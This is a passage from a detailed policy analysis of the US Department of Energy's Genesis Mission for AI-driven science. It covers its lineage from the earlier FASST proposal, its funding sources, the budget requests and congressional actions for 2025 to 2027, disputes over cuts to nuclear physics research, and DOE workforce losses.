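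Greatly speeding up one part of a research project can also have only a small effect on the whole. Gil told the committee that AI was making some work 100 to 10,000 times faster, and that a rival who adopted it first could become "1,000x better." According to his August newsletter, SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California had made a computer replica of its X-ray laser produce predictions more than a million times faster. But if such calculations take up a fifth of a project's time, making them instantaneous shortens the project by only a fifth. The team would then complete 25 percent more projects in a year. To double its output, it would have to halve the total time, including experiments and checking results.

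Some evidence of gains from AI comes from outside the mission. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google and outside researchers, surveyed more than 600 scientists and analyzed 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put into more research. For someone who works 40 hours a week, this is equivalent to getting about 21 percent more done. That is a large gain for a technology most scientists have used for only a few years, though well short of doubling.

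The same study found that the scientists had a growing backlog of untested ideas and strongly wanted ways to check AI's output. The backlog supports the design of the Genesis platform, because automated laboratories could test many of those ideas. It also suggests that DOE will get less from buying computers and models unless it also expands its capacity for experiments.

### Critics' doubts and Gil's replies

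The most common criticism is that the administration is weakening the science Genesis depends on. At the December 2025 hearing, Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, welcomed the mission but said that the administration had canceled billions of dollars in grants and dismissed "world-class scientists." It had also proposed a 7 percent cut to the Office of Science for fiscal year 2026. Gil argued at the same hearing that the country would fall behind if it did not give its laboratories the infrastructure they needed, which is a reason to spend more on the laboratories but does not address Ross's objection to the cuts.

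A related worry is that Genesis takes money from other research. In an interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission. The Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), which represents scientists and engineers in universities, industry and the laboratories, asked the administration in September to make core research its top priority in the 2028 budget. The coalition did not oppose Genesis, and proposed increases of $400 million for foundational research and $600 million for a group of national missions that includes Genesis, quantum technology and fusion.

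Members of Congress have also asked about duplication and security. Gil told Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, that DOE would not repeat other agencies' work, and that those agencies had asked to build on DOE's. Other lawmakers worried that AI agents could act without enough limits and that foreign rivals could copy the mission's models. Gil told FedScoop in February 2026 that one group of staff was using AI to attack the platform while another used AI to defend it. That should help protect the platform from hackers, but it doesn't by itself prevent an agent from running a dangerous experiment.

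In February, Gil declined to say how much money the mission would need in total. In November, a year after the launch, he told Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, that a lack of funding was keeping the mission from having as much impact as it should. Gil argued that the mission was making good progress with what it had, but he also called it a "decade-long endeavor" that could not reach its full scale "without Congress making it their own."

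## How much of the Genesis Mission was inherited from before 2025?

The Genesis Mission inherited most of its technical plan from work the laboratories had done before 2025, along with some of its early projects, supercomputers and leading scientists. The executive order, the deadlines and the money set aside for AI all came under Trump. Of the $320 million in awards DOE announced in December 2025, at least $126 million came from competitions it had opened under Biden. But those competitions belonged to a scientific computing program that began in 2001, not to FASST, the laboratory AI initiative DOE proposed in 2024. Congress never funded FASST, and DOE did not mention it when launching Genesis.

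### How FASST and Genesis compare

| Subject | FASST, as proposed in 2024 | Genesis Mission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Prepare DOE's classified and unclassified data for training AI | Do the same, and add data from other agencies and companies | Carried over |
| Computing | Develop more efficient supercomputers with industry | Use planned laboratory machines, others built in new partnerships with companies, and commercial cloud services | Changed |
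| Models | Build DOE's own foundation models for science and security | Build scientific models and connect them to commercial models and AI agents | Changed |
| Applications | Materials, fusion, the electric grid, nuclear weapons and clean energy | 26 challenges, including materials, fusion, the grid and nuclear deterrence | Carried over, without the emphasis on clean energy |
| Safety language | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in the title of one of four pillars | Security and reliability, mostly in technical documents | Dropped as a headline aim |
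| Partners | Universities and companies | Universities and companies, with a formal consortium, and other federal agencies | Carried over and enlarged |
| Legal basis | None of its own, since the bill to authorize it lapsed | An executive order, and a section of a 2025 law that covers part of the work | New |
| Money | None by name | Funds from the 2025 law and DOE's regular appropriations | New |

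The mission's technical approaches overlap closely with the laboratories' earlier proposals. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), a slide deck from March, lists surrogate models, foundation models and "self-driving" laboratories among these approaches, all of which the laboratories had proposed in their 2023 report. The deck even gives climate modeling as an example of a field that could benefit, although none of the 17 challenges in that month's call for proposals has climate in its title.

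DOE has also acknowledged some of the earlier planning. In August 2025 it invited the laboratories to form the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), which now develops AI models for Genesis. DOE's *The Transformational AI Models Consortium* (2025) refers applicants to the laboratories' 2020 and 2023 reports for examples of suitable models. Rick Stevens of Argonne, who helped lead both reports and argued for FASST in 2024, now leads the consortium, according to Argonne's *Argonne receives DOE funding to advance AI for science*.

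This is good evidence that Genesis grew out of the laboratories' own plans, but it doesn't show that Trump's officials copied FASST. Both programs drew on the same workshops, and almost any plan to use AI in science would need data, computers and models.

Genesis relies more on companies than DOE's plans for FASST did. Stevens had argued in 2024 that companies would not meet DOE's needs by themselves. Gil (2025) told laboratory staff in *Under Secretary Gil's Letter to the Community* that companies were building AI supercomputers that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while DOE used to be impressed by machines that cost billions. He wanted DOE to use that investment and called partnerships "our only path to success." DOE had planned to work with companies under FASST too, but the main products were supposed to be its own foundation models. The Genesis platform also gives researchers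 access to commercial models, and DOE asked ModCon to consider ways of combining language models with specialized scientific ones.

### Which of the December 2025 awards began under Biden?

When DOE announced its first Genesis awards, Zhang reported that they appeared to mix new initiatives with existing plans, since some of the competitions had opened in 2024. DOE's funding notices make it possible to identify most of the older ones:

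| Award | Amount | When DOE opened the competition |
|---|---|---|
| SciDAC institutes | $78.8 million | December 19, 2024, under Biden |
| SciDAC partnerships in basic energy sciences | $47.6 million | January 17, 2025, under Biden |
| American Science Cloud | $40 million | About August 2025, under Trump |
| ModCon | $30 million | August 22, 2025, under Trump |
| Robotics and other AI projects | $87 million | Unclear, but at least partly with money from the 2025 law |
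| Research at user facilities | $30 million | Unclear, but possibly 2023 |

The list of amounts comes from Strategic Partnerships, which publishes a newsletter on government contracts. The amounts total $313.4 million, slightly less than the "over $320 million" in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). DOE's award lists confirm several of the sums, but the newsletter is the only source for the $87 million figure.

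Under the Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing (SciDAC) program, the Department of Energy (DOE) pays mathematicians, computer scientists and researchers in other fields to write software that makes good use of its supercomputers. DOE's *Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing (SciDAC) Institutes* (2024) announces the only one of the December competitions that clearly dates from 2024. DOE initially offered $75 million, according to insideHPC's *DOE Issues $75M SciDAC Funding Opportunity* (2024).

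DOE chose three institutes to fund. Livermore leads FASTMath, which develops mathematical methods for simulating complex physical systems. Argonne leads RAPIDS3, which works on AI, data and making scientific software run faster. Pacific Northwest leads the Learning-Accelerated Domain Science institute (LEADS). Much of the money went to existing collaborations, since FASTMath and an earlier version of RAPIDS3 had already worked together for years.

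The second SciDAC competition opened three days before Trump's inauguration. The Department of Energy's *Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing (SciDAC)* (2025) shows that DOE still held a webinar for applicants on January 30, ten days after he took office, and kept an April deadline for proposals. DOE then chose five projects, only two of which mention AI in their titles (Department of Energy, 2025). Berkeley's project will build an AI research planner for materials science, and Sandia's will use AI to study how materials wear down and repair themselves at the nanoscale. The titles of the other three concern quantum effects in molecules and materials. Those teams may also use AI, but their projects look more like conventional scientific computing, which suggests that DOE used a broad definition of AI investment.

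The two competitions account for about 40 percent of the $320 million. Adding the last item on the newsletter's list could bring the share to nearly half. In September 2023 the Department of Energy (2023) announced $30 million for "Research to Accelerate Scientific Advances at User Facilities," the same title and amount as the item from December 2025. The 2023 award was for three projects lasting up to five years, and the department had only $6 million of the money at the time. The later item may be the same award, a second one of equal size or a mistake in the newsletter.

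DOE began the American Science Cloud and ModCon, which it calls the cornerstones of Genesis, before Trump signed the Genesis order, though neither was a Biden program. Congress provided for both in its July 2025 budget law, and ModCon proposals were due on September 15, ten weeks before the order. The cloud builds on an existing program to connect DOE's supercomputers and data facilities.

The Biden-era share has fallen as DOE has made more awards. By October 2026, DOE had announced another $409 million in awards from a competition it opened in March 2026. The two SciDAC competitions make up about 17 percent of the combined total.

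DOE was also funding similar research before FASST. In February 2024, three months before it announced FASST, it offered $36 million for work that included foundation models and automated laboratories, according to insideHPC's *DOE $36M Funding Opportunity* (2024). Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL projects included in $67 million from DOE* reports that the laboratory led or co-led six projects in a round of AI for Science awards. The laboratories could therefore keep developing these methods when FASST failed.

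### Supercomputers that span both administrations

Trump's officials announced several new laboratory supercomputers in 2025, but at least two were replacements that the laboratories had been planning for years. DOE's March 2026 timeline labels Doudna, at Berkeley, as NERSC-10 and Discovery, at Oak Ridge, as OLCF-6. These are the next numbers in each computing center's regular series of machines, after Berkeley's Perlmutter and Oak Ridge's Frontier. Both laboratories had begun seeking bids by 2024, before the Trump administration took office and chose the suppliers.

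Solstice, at Argonne, is better evidence of a new policy than Doudna or Discovery, because there is no sign that its procurement began under Biden. DOE is developing it with Oracle and Nvidia, in a kind of arrangement it calls a "novel" public-private partnership. The timeline lists Solstice separately from ALCF-4, the next machine in Argonne's own series.

Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, opened in 2024 under Biden and spent its first year on unclassified research in subjects such as materials, disease and the electric grid. In 2025, under Trump, Los Alamos moved it to a classified network. NNSA (2025) wrote that this "was always" the plan, so the move itself was not a change of policy.

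By August 2025 Venado was running OpenAI's reasoning models for scientists at all three weapons laboratories. OpenAI had announced the agreement on January 30, ten days after Trump took office, so negotiations almost certainly began under Biden. Los Alamos had already worked with OpenAI on improving AI safety and assessing how well the company's models could reason.

### DOE land for AI data centers

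Biden also began offering DOE land for private AI data centers. On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, he ordered DOE to identify at least three sites that companies could lease. In April, Trump's DOE published a list of 16 possible sites. In July it chose four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, and a former uranium enrichment plant in Paducah, Kentucky.

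Trump revoked Biden's order that same month but continued to offer the land. The main difference was that Trump dropped Biden's condition that developers provide enough new clean power for their data centers.

### Was the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies renamed or abolished?

The Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies ran FASST, so what happened to that office is one possible link between FASST and the Genesis Mission. DOE created the office in December 2023 and at the same time dissolved the AI office left over from Trump's first term. Most of the older office's work went to the Office of Science and the department's chief information officer, according to FedScoop's *Energy Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office’s work transferred to other agency subgroups*. Helena Fu became director of the new office and DOE's chief AI officer.

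On November 20, 2025, four days before Trump signed the Genesis order, DOE published a new organization chart that did not include Fu's old office. *DOE Creates New Fusion Office as Part of Major Reorganization* (McKenzie, 2025) reported that the office had become the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps, as did *DOE Releases Updated Agency Structure and Organization Chart* (McDonald, Hantson and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight.

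Two trade publications described the change differently. Nuclear News' *The DOE reorganization’s impact on nuclear* (2025) called the Roadmaps office new and said the old office was no longer listed. FedScoop's *Energy restructure includes fusion, AI and quantum offices* suggested that some of the old office's functions might have moved to the new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. DOE did not answer FedScoop's questions about what several of the new offices would do.

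The old office most likely kept its place on the chart under a new name but lost its leading role in AI. Nuclear News was comparing the names on the old and new charts, so a renamed office would seem to have disappeared. It also counted the Office of Technology Commercialization as new, although the other two accounts identify it as the renamed Office of Technology Transitions. But FedScoop may also be right about the functions, because the old office covered AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and semiconductors, and DOE now has a separate office for the first two.

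It is less clear how much the new AI office does. McDonald and colleagues expected it to coordinate DOE's work on supercomputers and AI. In December 2025 Gil told the House Science Committee that basic research in quantum science and fusion would stay in the Office of Science, while the new offices helped companies turn it into working products (Zhang (2025), in *House Science Committee Questions DOE Science Chief About Agency Reorganization*). Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, asked Gil for the number of staff in each office before and after the reorganization, because the organization chart would not show whether an office had enough staff to do its job.

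A former senior manager in the Office of Science told Cho, a reporter for *Science*, that the reorganization might be a "performative" gesture to please the White House, but still thought the office was losing influence. Robert Rosner, a former director of Argonne, worried that the White House's focus on fashionable technologies would weaken the bipartisan support that basic research has had for 80 years.

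### The change in vocabulary

DOE described FASST and Genesis in very different political language. In July 2024 it wrote that FASST would "harness AI for the public good," with "safe, trustworthy" systems that would help produce affordable clean energy. *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) promises "American energy dominance" and a "new golden era of American discovery."

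The two announcements have more in common in what they say about the laboratories. Both mention 17 laboratories and about 40,000 staff, and both make very large claims. Under FASST, DOE wanted to build the world's most powerful scientific AI systems, and under Genesis it plans to build the most complex and powerful scientific instrument ever made.

DOE also edited Biden-era funding calls that it kept. On January 13, 2025, a week before the inauguration, it issued *Competitive Portfolios for Advanced Scientific Computing Research* (2025), a call for laboratories to propose research on managing and visualizing data. It later amended the call to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion and to plans for promoting inclusive research, but kept the competition open.

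Some of the pre-2025 language remained. In the August 2025 ModCon call, DOE still encouraged people from underrepresented groups to apply, probably because it reused standard text. The term "AI-ready" is as common in Genesis documents as it was in FASST's.

DOE kept safety in the technical work but used the word less prominently. In the ModCon call, it encourages laboratories to develop ways to explain a model's answers and show how uncertain those answers are. The consortium also has a team for "safety and security." These efforts could make scientific models more reliable, but they are narrower than FASST's stated aim of learning how AI systems behave at scale.

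### What was new

The clearest difference between FASST and Genesis is the president's involvement. A deputy energy secretary announced FASST, whereas Trump launched Genesis by executive order. The deadlines in that order took effect immediately, while DOE's proposal for FASST had no firm schedule and the Senate bill that would have set one never became law.

DOE also gave Genesis a much more ambitious goal. Genesis aims to double the country's scientific productivity within a decade, and Gil's letter sets a target of five years for the national laboratories. To meet that target, the laboratories would have to become about 15 percent more productive every year. Gil also gives quantum computing almost as much attention as AI, although it was not one of FASST's four pillars.

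Automated laboratories were an old idea that gained funding and prominence under Genesis. They became part of its central platform, and the Department of Energy (DOE) funded 14 projects in robotics and automation in December 2025. DOE's *HR1 and FY 2025 AI Investments* lists a Brookhaven project on humanoid robots and a Berkeley project on automatically finding faults in a self-driving biology laboratory. Argonne researchers plan to record human scientists at work and use the recordings to train a robot assistant.

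Genesis has also spread well beyond DOE. In July 2026 more than 15 agencies made commitments worth over $5 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). That is less than half of what senators originally wanted to authorize for FASST, an amount Congress never provided. The $5 billion includes research awards from many agencies rather than being a single new appropriation, and the agencies may have planned to fund some of that research anyway.

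### Did anyone credit FASST?

In its launch announcement, DOE credited Trump's January 2025 order on AI and his AI Action Plan. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, added that Genesis was "building on decades of innovation" at the laboratories. John Wagner, who chaired the laboratory directors' council, said it would unlock the laboratories' full potential. Neither Williams nor Wagner mentioned FASST. Gil did not mention it in his letter to laboratory staff either, though he discussed the Manhattan Project and the history of computing back to Gottfried Leibniz in the 17th century.

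The White House came close to admitting that Genesis had inherited its main resources. In its November 2025 fact sheet, it wrote that the large amounts of data and computing power AI needs "already exist within DOE’s National Laboratories." But it credited the Trump administration with bringing AI to those resources and described Biden's AI policies as harmful. This is misleading, because the laboratories were already using AI on their data under Biden and during Trump's first term. In its AI strategy two months before the launch, the Department of Energy (2025) traced its own work on AI back to the 1960s.

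Biden's officials had given their predecessors no more credit. When DOE released its plan for FASST in 2024, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm said it built on the department's role as steward of the nation's advanced supercomputers. The announcement did not mention that the laboratories had held their first big planning meetings on AI for science during Trump's first term. Officials in both administrations preferred to credit the nonpartisan laboratories.

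Lockwood, the supercomputing specialist, who is outside the government, made the most direct statement of a link when he added a warning to his notes on FASST that Genesis had "replaced" it. That fairly describes the two programs' places in DOE's plans, but Genesis inherited no budget or projects from FASST, which had never had any of its own.

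## Who paid for the laboratories' AI work, and what was cut?

Congress paid for most of the laboratories' AI work between 2024 and 2026 through DOE's regular science and weapons budgets. It also provided $265 million for AI in a July 2025 budget law, four months before Trump launched the Genesis Mission. Trump has twice asked Congress to cut the Office of Science's budget by more than a tenth. Congress rejected the first request and is still considering the second. Genesis had no appropriation of its own in 2026, so it had to compete with other research for money, but public figures don't show how much other research lost as a result.

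### Why an executive order brings no money

Under the Constitution, the government can spend only what Congress has appropriated, and moving money between accounts generally requires Congress's permission. Trump's order therefore left DOE to pay for Genesis from its existing accounts. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, traces most of the award money to DOE's regular annual appropriations, including money for efforts that the Office of Science was already funding. Some came from the July 2025 law, and some from the money that laboratories set aside in their budgets for research of their own choosing.

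DOE also has some freedom to move money within an account. Agencies have historically followed the instructions in Congress's explanatory statements, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *One Year into the Trump Administration*, DOE moved more than $1 billion away from core clean-energy programs in 2025 despite such instructions. DOE can therefore expand a program that has no budget line of its own by taking money from others in the same account, without a vote in Congress.

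### The Office of Science, year by year

The Office of Science's budget is the best guide to civilian funding. It was $8.24 billion in fiscal year 2024, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*.

| Fiscal year | President's request | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $8.58 billion (Biden) | $8.24 billion, and separately $150 million for DOE's AI work in the July 2025 law |
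| 2026 | $7.09 billion (Trump) | $8.25 billion, plus $150 million repurposed from the 2021 infrastructure law |
| 2027 | $7.14 billion, plus $1.2 billion for Genesis in a separate office (Trump) | Not finished; a House committee approved $8.53 billion and nothing for the separate office |

The two sums of $150 million are unrelated. Congress provided the first for AI and the second for the Office of Science's activities in general.

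### The July 2025 budget law

Congress passed the 2025 law through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve some budget bills by a simple majority. The $150 million for DOE was mainly for cleaning and preparing data to train self-improving AI models for science and engineering, and also for first steps toward building those models. NNSA received another $115 million to use AI to speed up its work.

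The $150 million was far less than the $12 billion that two senators had proposed to authorize for FASST, but DOE could spend it. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, credited the law with "helping to kickstart Genesis," because it paid for some of the awards DOE announced in December 2025 (Zhang reported the remark). Those awards totaled $320 million, so even if DOE put the whole $150 million into them, at least $170 million must have come from other accounts.

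The reconciliation money was also one-time funding, so DOE would need regular appropriations to continue the same work. The administration was asking Congress to cut the main account that could fund it.

### The 2026 budget

Trump's 2026 budget request would have cut the Office of Science by 14 percent. Representative Deborah Ross gave the figure as 7 percent at the December 2025 hearing on Genesis, but that was probably the proposed cut to DOE as a whole, which the Federation of American Scientists puts at 7.0 percent.

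The laboratories reportedly planned to lay off 3,000 or more scientists and other staff if Congress agreed to the request. Congress instead passed an act on January 15, 2026, that cut DOE's overall budget by only 1.4 percent and gave the Office of Science slightly more than the year before. With the repurposed infrastructure money, the office's total came to $8.4 billion.

Within that total, nuclear research received the largest increase, $62 million, while Congress cut laboratory infrastructure by nearly the same amount, according to *Congress Cuts Dept of Energy Dollars, Shifts IIJA Funding* by Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending.

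Congress did not set aside money for Genesis, so DOE had to assemble it from other funds. According to Stephenson's *DOE Office of Nuclear Physics Report* (2026), DOE planned to use current and earlier years' funds for the $293.76 million competition it opened that March. The Office of Science was running the competition with five other offices, including those for nuclear energy, electricity and environmental cleanup, so some of the money may have come from outside the science budget.

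### How a level total can hide a cut

The administration sent Congress its 2027 request on April 3, 2026. The next month, Wright, Williams and Walsh (2026), in *Testimony of Secretary of Energy Christopher Wright*, told senators that the budget "funds $8.3 billion for science programs." That is about what Congress had provided for 2026, so a listener could easily have concluded that science funding would stay the same. The parts of the total moved in opposite directions:

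| | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Science | $8.25 billion | $7.14 billion | Down $1.11 billion (13 percent) |
| Separate Genesis funding | None | $1.20 billion | Up $1.20 billion |
| Total for "science programs" | $8.25 billion | $8.34 billion | Up $0.09 billion (1 percent) |

The total would rise by 1 percent even though the office that funds most of DOE's basic research would lose more than an eighth of its budget. But the total would fall slightly if the 2026 baseline included the $150 million in repurposed infrastructure money.

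The cuts would also be much deeper in some fields than in others. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports a proposed cut of 54 percent to biological and environmental research and 20 percent to basic energy sciences, which covers materials and chemistry. High-energy physics and nuclear physics would each lose 9 percent. Funding for modeling the Earth and its environment would fall by 76 percent, and the remainder would focus on "harnessing AI" and working with Genesis.

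Advanced Scientific Computing Research, which pays for much of the laboratories' AI work, would lose only 1 percent. But the administration wanted to cut its research in mathematics and computing to spend more on supercomputers, quantum information science and AI.

The separate $1.2 billion would go to DOE's new Office of AI and Quantum. Most of it would pay for three new supercomputers at Oak Ridge and Argonne, including the cost of running them and upgrading the laboratories to house them. DOE is developing these machines with private companies, so the request suggests that such partnerships still need a lot of public money.

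Zhang traces the $1.2 billion for Genesis to unspent funds for hydrogen hubs, regional projects to produce and use hydrogen fuel, which Congress had paid for in the 2021 infrastructure law. That fits with the Congressional Research Service account of the request, which includes $4.7 billion in transfers from the same law. It is also misleading, then, to say that the administration simply moved the money from the Office of Science to Genesis. *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, by the staff of the House Science Committee, comes close to this when it says the money was "reallocated."

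The administration still chose to propose both changes at once, when it could have asked Congress to use the hydrogen money to prevent some of the cuts to basic research. It was also asking for money that Congress had just decided not to take. Both chambers had considered taking the hydrogen funds in their 2026 bills but dropped the idea in the final act.

The weapons laboratories would do much better. The request for NNSA was 29 percent above its regular 2026 appropriation. APS News (2026), published by the American Physical Society, gives the increase as 12 percent because it includes money from the reconciliation law in NNSA's 2026 total. Most of NNSA's budget, however, pays for warheads, factories and other work that has little to do with AI.

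### Where the 2027 budget stands

The House Appropriations Committee (2026) sent its energy and water bill, H.R. 9022, to the full House on May 22. The bill would give the Office of Science $275 million (3 percent) more than in 2026 and would not fund the Office of AI and Quantum. It also would not make the $4.7 billion in transfers, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *House Appropriations Committee Passes FY2027 Dept of Energy Funding Bill*.

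The committee's chairman, Tom Cole, an Oklahoma Republican, said the bill included support for the Genesis mission, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies. DOE would presumably have to provide that support through its existing offices.

In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft that would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work in three DOE offices. That ceiling is 39 percent of what the administration requested for the separate office.

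Neither version is law. In early December, DOE and the laboratories were operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11, according to Wilkinson. Congress could pass a full-year bill by then or extend the stopgap. If it extends the stopgap, Genesis would probably continue to depend on other programs' accounts.

At a Washington think tank in April, Gil said Congress had given the mission "fantastic support" but that the country needed more AI supercomputing to stay ahead of China (Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*).

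### Would any bill write Genesis into law?

Congress does not appear to have passed a law creating the Genesis Mission, and no bill to do so seems close to passing. The July 2025 law supports part of the mission's work but predates it. DOE's older AI research program is established by law, but Congress authorized specific sums for it only through 2025.

Gil was seeking support in Congress in November 2026. According to Wilkinson, this effort included demonstrations and "technical assistance" for both parties on the relevant committees. In Congress, that term often means an agency's advice on draft legislation. The drafts could be for a law establishing Genesis or, just as easily, for the 2027 appropriations.

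A statute would prevent the next president from ending the mission by signing an order, but it would not guarantee money, as the final version of the Senate's FASST bill showed. The Senate's draft spending plan for 2027 would allow money for Genesis by name, but Congress would have to decide again for 2028.

### What is in the $5 billion?

In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments to Genesis from over 15 federal agencies. It did not give a sum for any of them, so the announcement can't support a breakdown in dollars. It does describe what many of the agencies will contribute. Several of them faced large cuts in Trump's own 2027 request, which APS News summarizes:

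| Agency | Examples of its part in Genesis | Trump's 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | Basic research in biology, and work on automated laboratories | 54 percent cut |
| NASA | More than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft | 47 percent cut to its science division |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Data from long-term health studies and on childhood cancer | 10 percent cut to the National Institutes of Health |
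| National Institute of Standards and Technology | Work on automated laboratories and detecting biological threats | 28 percent cut |
| Department of the Interior | Data on minerals, water and underground energy | Cut to basic research at the US Geological Survey |
| Defense Department | Work on weapon parts, drug discovery and quantum technology | Cut to basic research |

These are requests, and Congress had rejected many of the administration's proposed cuts to DOE the year before. But they make it unlikely that the agencies were offering money on top of growing budgets.

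Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, testified to the House Science Committee on the day of the announcement that the $5 billion would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

Probably little of the $5 billion was new money from Congress, but some of it may still reflect a real change in spending. The National Science Foundation, for example, could have funded AI projects in place of other research, which would change its spending but not its total budget, or it could have just counted AI projects it had already planned. The White House did not publish enough detail to show how much of each occurred. Even if the total includes every Genesis award DOE had announced by then, about $570 million,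 there is no public account of the source of the other $4.4 billion or so.

Some contributions also aren't cash. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, will offer medical records and genetic data it has already collected. Using them on DOE's supercomputers could be very valuable for research, but the cost of collecting the data is a poor measure of what Genesis adds.

The same caution applies to the $2.5 billion that companies have committed, according to Wilkinson. Their contributions include computing time, access to AI models, and tokens (the units of text that companies use to charge for a model). The value of these contributions depends on prices the companies set, and a laboratory can't use them to pay its scientists.

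Asad Ramzanali, chief of staff of the White House science office under Biden, welcomed DOE's $293 million Genesis competition but worried about the rest of federal research. Trump had asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget from $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, a reduction more than 16 times the size of the competition. Ramzanali told Liu that the two agencies do different jobs and that the country needs both. A representative of the foundation also called its work complementary to DOE's.

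### Did Genesis take money from other research?

Physicists worried about this from the beginning. When DOE reorganized in November 2025, observers said the Office of Science could shrink and be left with the subjects nobody else wanted (Cho, 2025, *DOE boost for AI, fusion could squeeze basic research*).

The most specific complaint came from nuclear physics, the study of the atomic nucleus. By the end of March 2026, leaders of the American Physical Society's Division of Nuclear Physics had sent Congress a letter, *Support for research in nuclear physics*, which they also posted as a petition. In it, they thank Congress for giving DOE's nuclear physics program $866 million for 2026, its highest budget ever and 5 percent more than in 2025. But researchers had recently learned that DOE expected to cut most of their research budgets by a third.

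The division warned that this would end funding for more than a third of university research groups. It suggested two causes: DOE's interpretation of Congress's instruction to give priority to running the program's facilities, and the lack of dedicated money for Genesis. The division's leaders had an interest in the outcome because they represent the scientists who would lose funding, but they did not oppose the use of AI and called their community "excited" about it.

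A record budget can include a deep cut to research because most of the money goes to other things. In June, Stephenson estimated that DOE would spend $481.4 million of the 2026 total on facilities such as particle accelerators, $175.0 million on construction and equipment, and $209.9 million on research. These figures confirm that research was the smaller part of the budget, but not that it was cut by one-third. The research figure may include AI or quantum projects as well as the grants that university groups have traditionally relied on.

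Gil denied in the November 2026 interview with Zhang that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis, and the budget totals give his denial some support. Congress kept the Office of Science's funding at about the same level in 2026, and the nuclear physics program grew. The $293.76 million competition equaled less than 4 percent of the office's appropriation, and five other offices took part. DOE also continued its annual call for basic research proposals. In September 2026 it offered up to $400 million in fields that included nuclear physics, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Up to $400 Million for Basic Research* (2026).

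But the complaint is about how DOE divided the money within these totals, so the totals can't settle the argument. Genesis had no appropriation of its own, so any regular science funds DOE put into it were unavailable for other uses. A sum that is small in an $8 billion budget could also be large for a field with about $210 million for research. Properly testing Gil's denial would require knowing how much each science program contributed to Genesis and how it had planned to spend the money.

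The answer also depends on what counts as diversion. Two of the Genesis challenges are about nuclear and particle physics, one on unifying physics "from quarks to the cosmos" and the other on improving accelerators. Nuclear physicists could therefore win back some of the money by proposing AI projects. DOE might reasonably call this a new way to fund nuclear physics, though a group that had lost its grant for building detectors might disagree.

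The plans for 2027 suggest that Genesis is only part of the reason nuclear physics research is losing money. The House committee would give nuclear physics $871 million, about $5 million more than in 2026, yet Stephenson expects research funding to fall by about $10 million. The committee would provide $200 million for the Electron-Ion Collider, which is being built at Brookhaven to study the inside of the proton. That is at least $25 million more than the program had for all its projects in 2026, several times the increase in its total budget. Trump's request also includes $200 million for the collider, but it would give nuclear physics only $791.4 million in total and cut research by $62.1 million, or about 30 percent of the June estimate.

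## Did being housed in laboratories make the difference?

The laboratories probably protected the people and machines behind DOE's AI work, but they don't explain why the work grew. AI programs outside the laboratories also survived the change of president, and clean-energy research shrank at one laboratory. The best evidence that the laboratories mattered is that DOE's federal workforce fell by about a quarter in 2025, while there is no sign of losses on that scale at the contractor-run laboratories.

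### What would count as evidence?

If AI work survived because it was in laboratories, an ordinary government office with the same political support would have done worse. Survival alone can't prove this, since the work might have survived anywhere. Better evidence would be an AI program outside the laboratories that failed even though the new administration liked it, or a laboratory that kept up work the administration disliked. The ideal test would be a president trying to end laboratory AI research, but neither Biden nor Trump has wanted to.

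Being housed in a laboratory might protect a program in several ways. Most of the staff are not federal employees, the equipment took years to buy, and the money comes from broad budget accounts. The weapons laboratories also have nuclear knowledge that exists nowhere else in the country, and members of Congress defend laboratories in their own states.

### Contractor staff and federal staff

The administration's main tool for shrinking agencies in 2025 was the Deferred Resignation Program, which gave federal employees months of paid leave if they agreed to resign. *DOE Workforce*, a November 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that more than 3,000 DOE employees, about 19 percent of the department's staff, took the offer. With other departures, the workforce fell by about 25 percent over the year. APS News' *Science Policy News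 from AIP* (March 2026) gave a lower figure, 17 percent, perhaps because it counted different dates or offices.

Computer scientists at Oak Ridge work for a contractor, so the program did not apply to them. The difference is visible within NNSA, which had 1,991 federal employees early in fiscal year 2025 and had lost 236 of them, or 11.9 percent, by early 2026. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* puts the contractor workforce these employees oversee at about 70,000, while the Congressional Research Service put it at more than 57,000 in 2024. The two agencies may count differently, but there is no sign in their figures of a similar fall among contractors.

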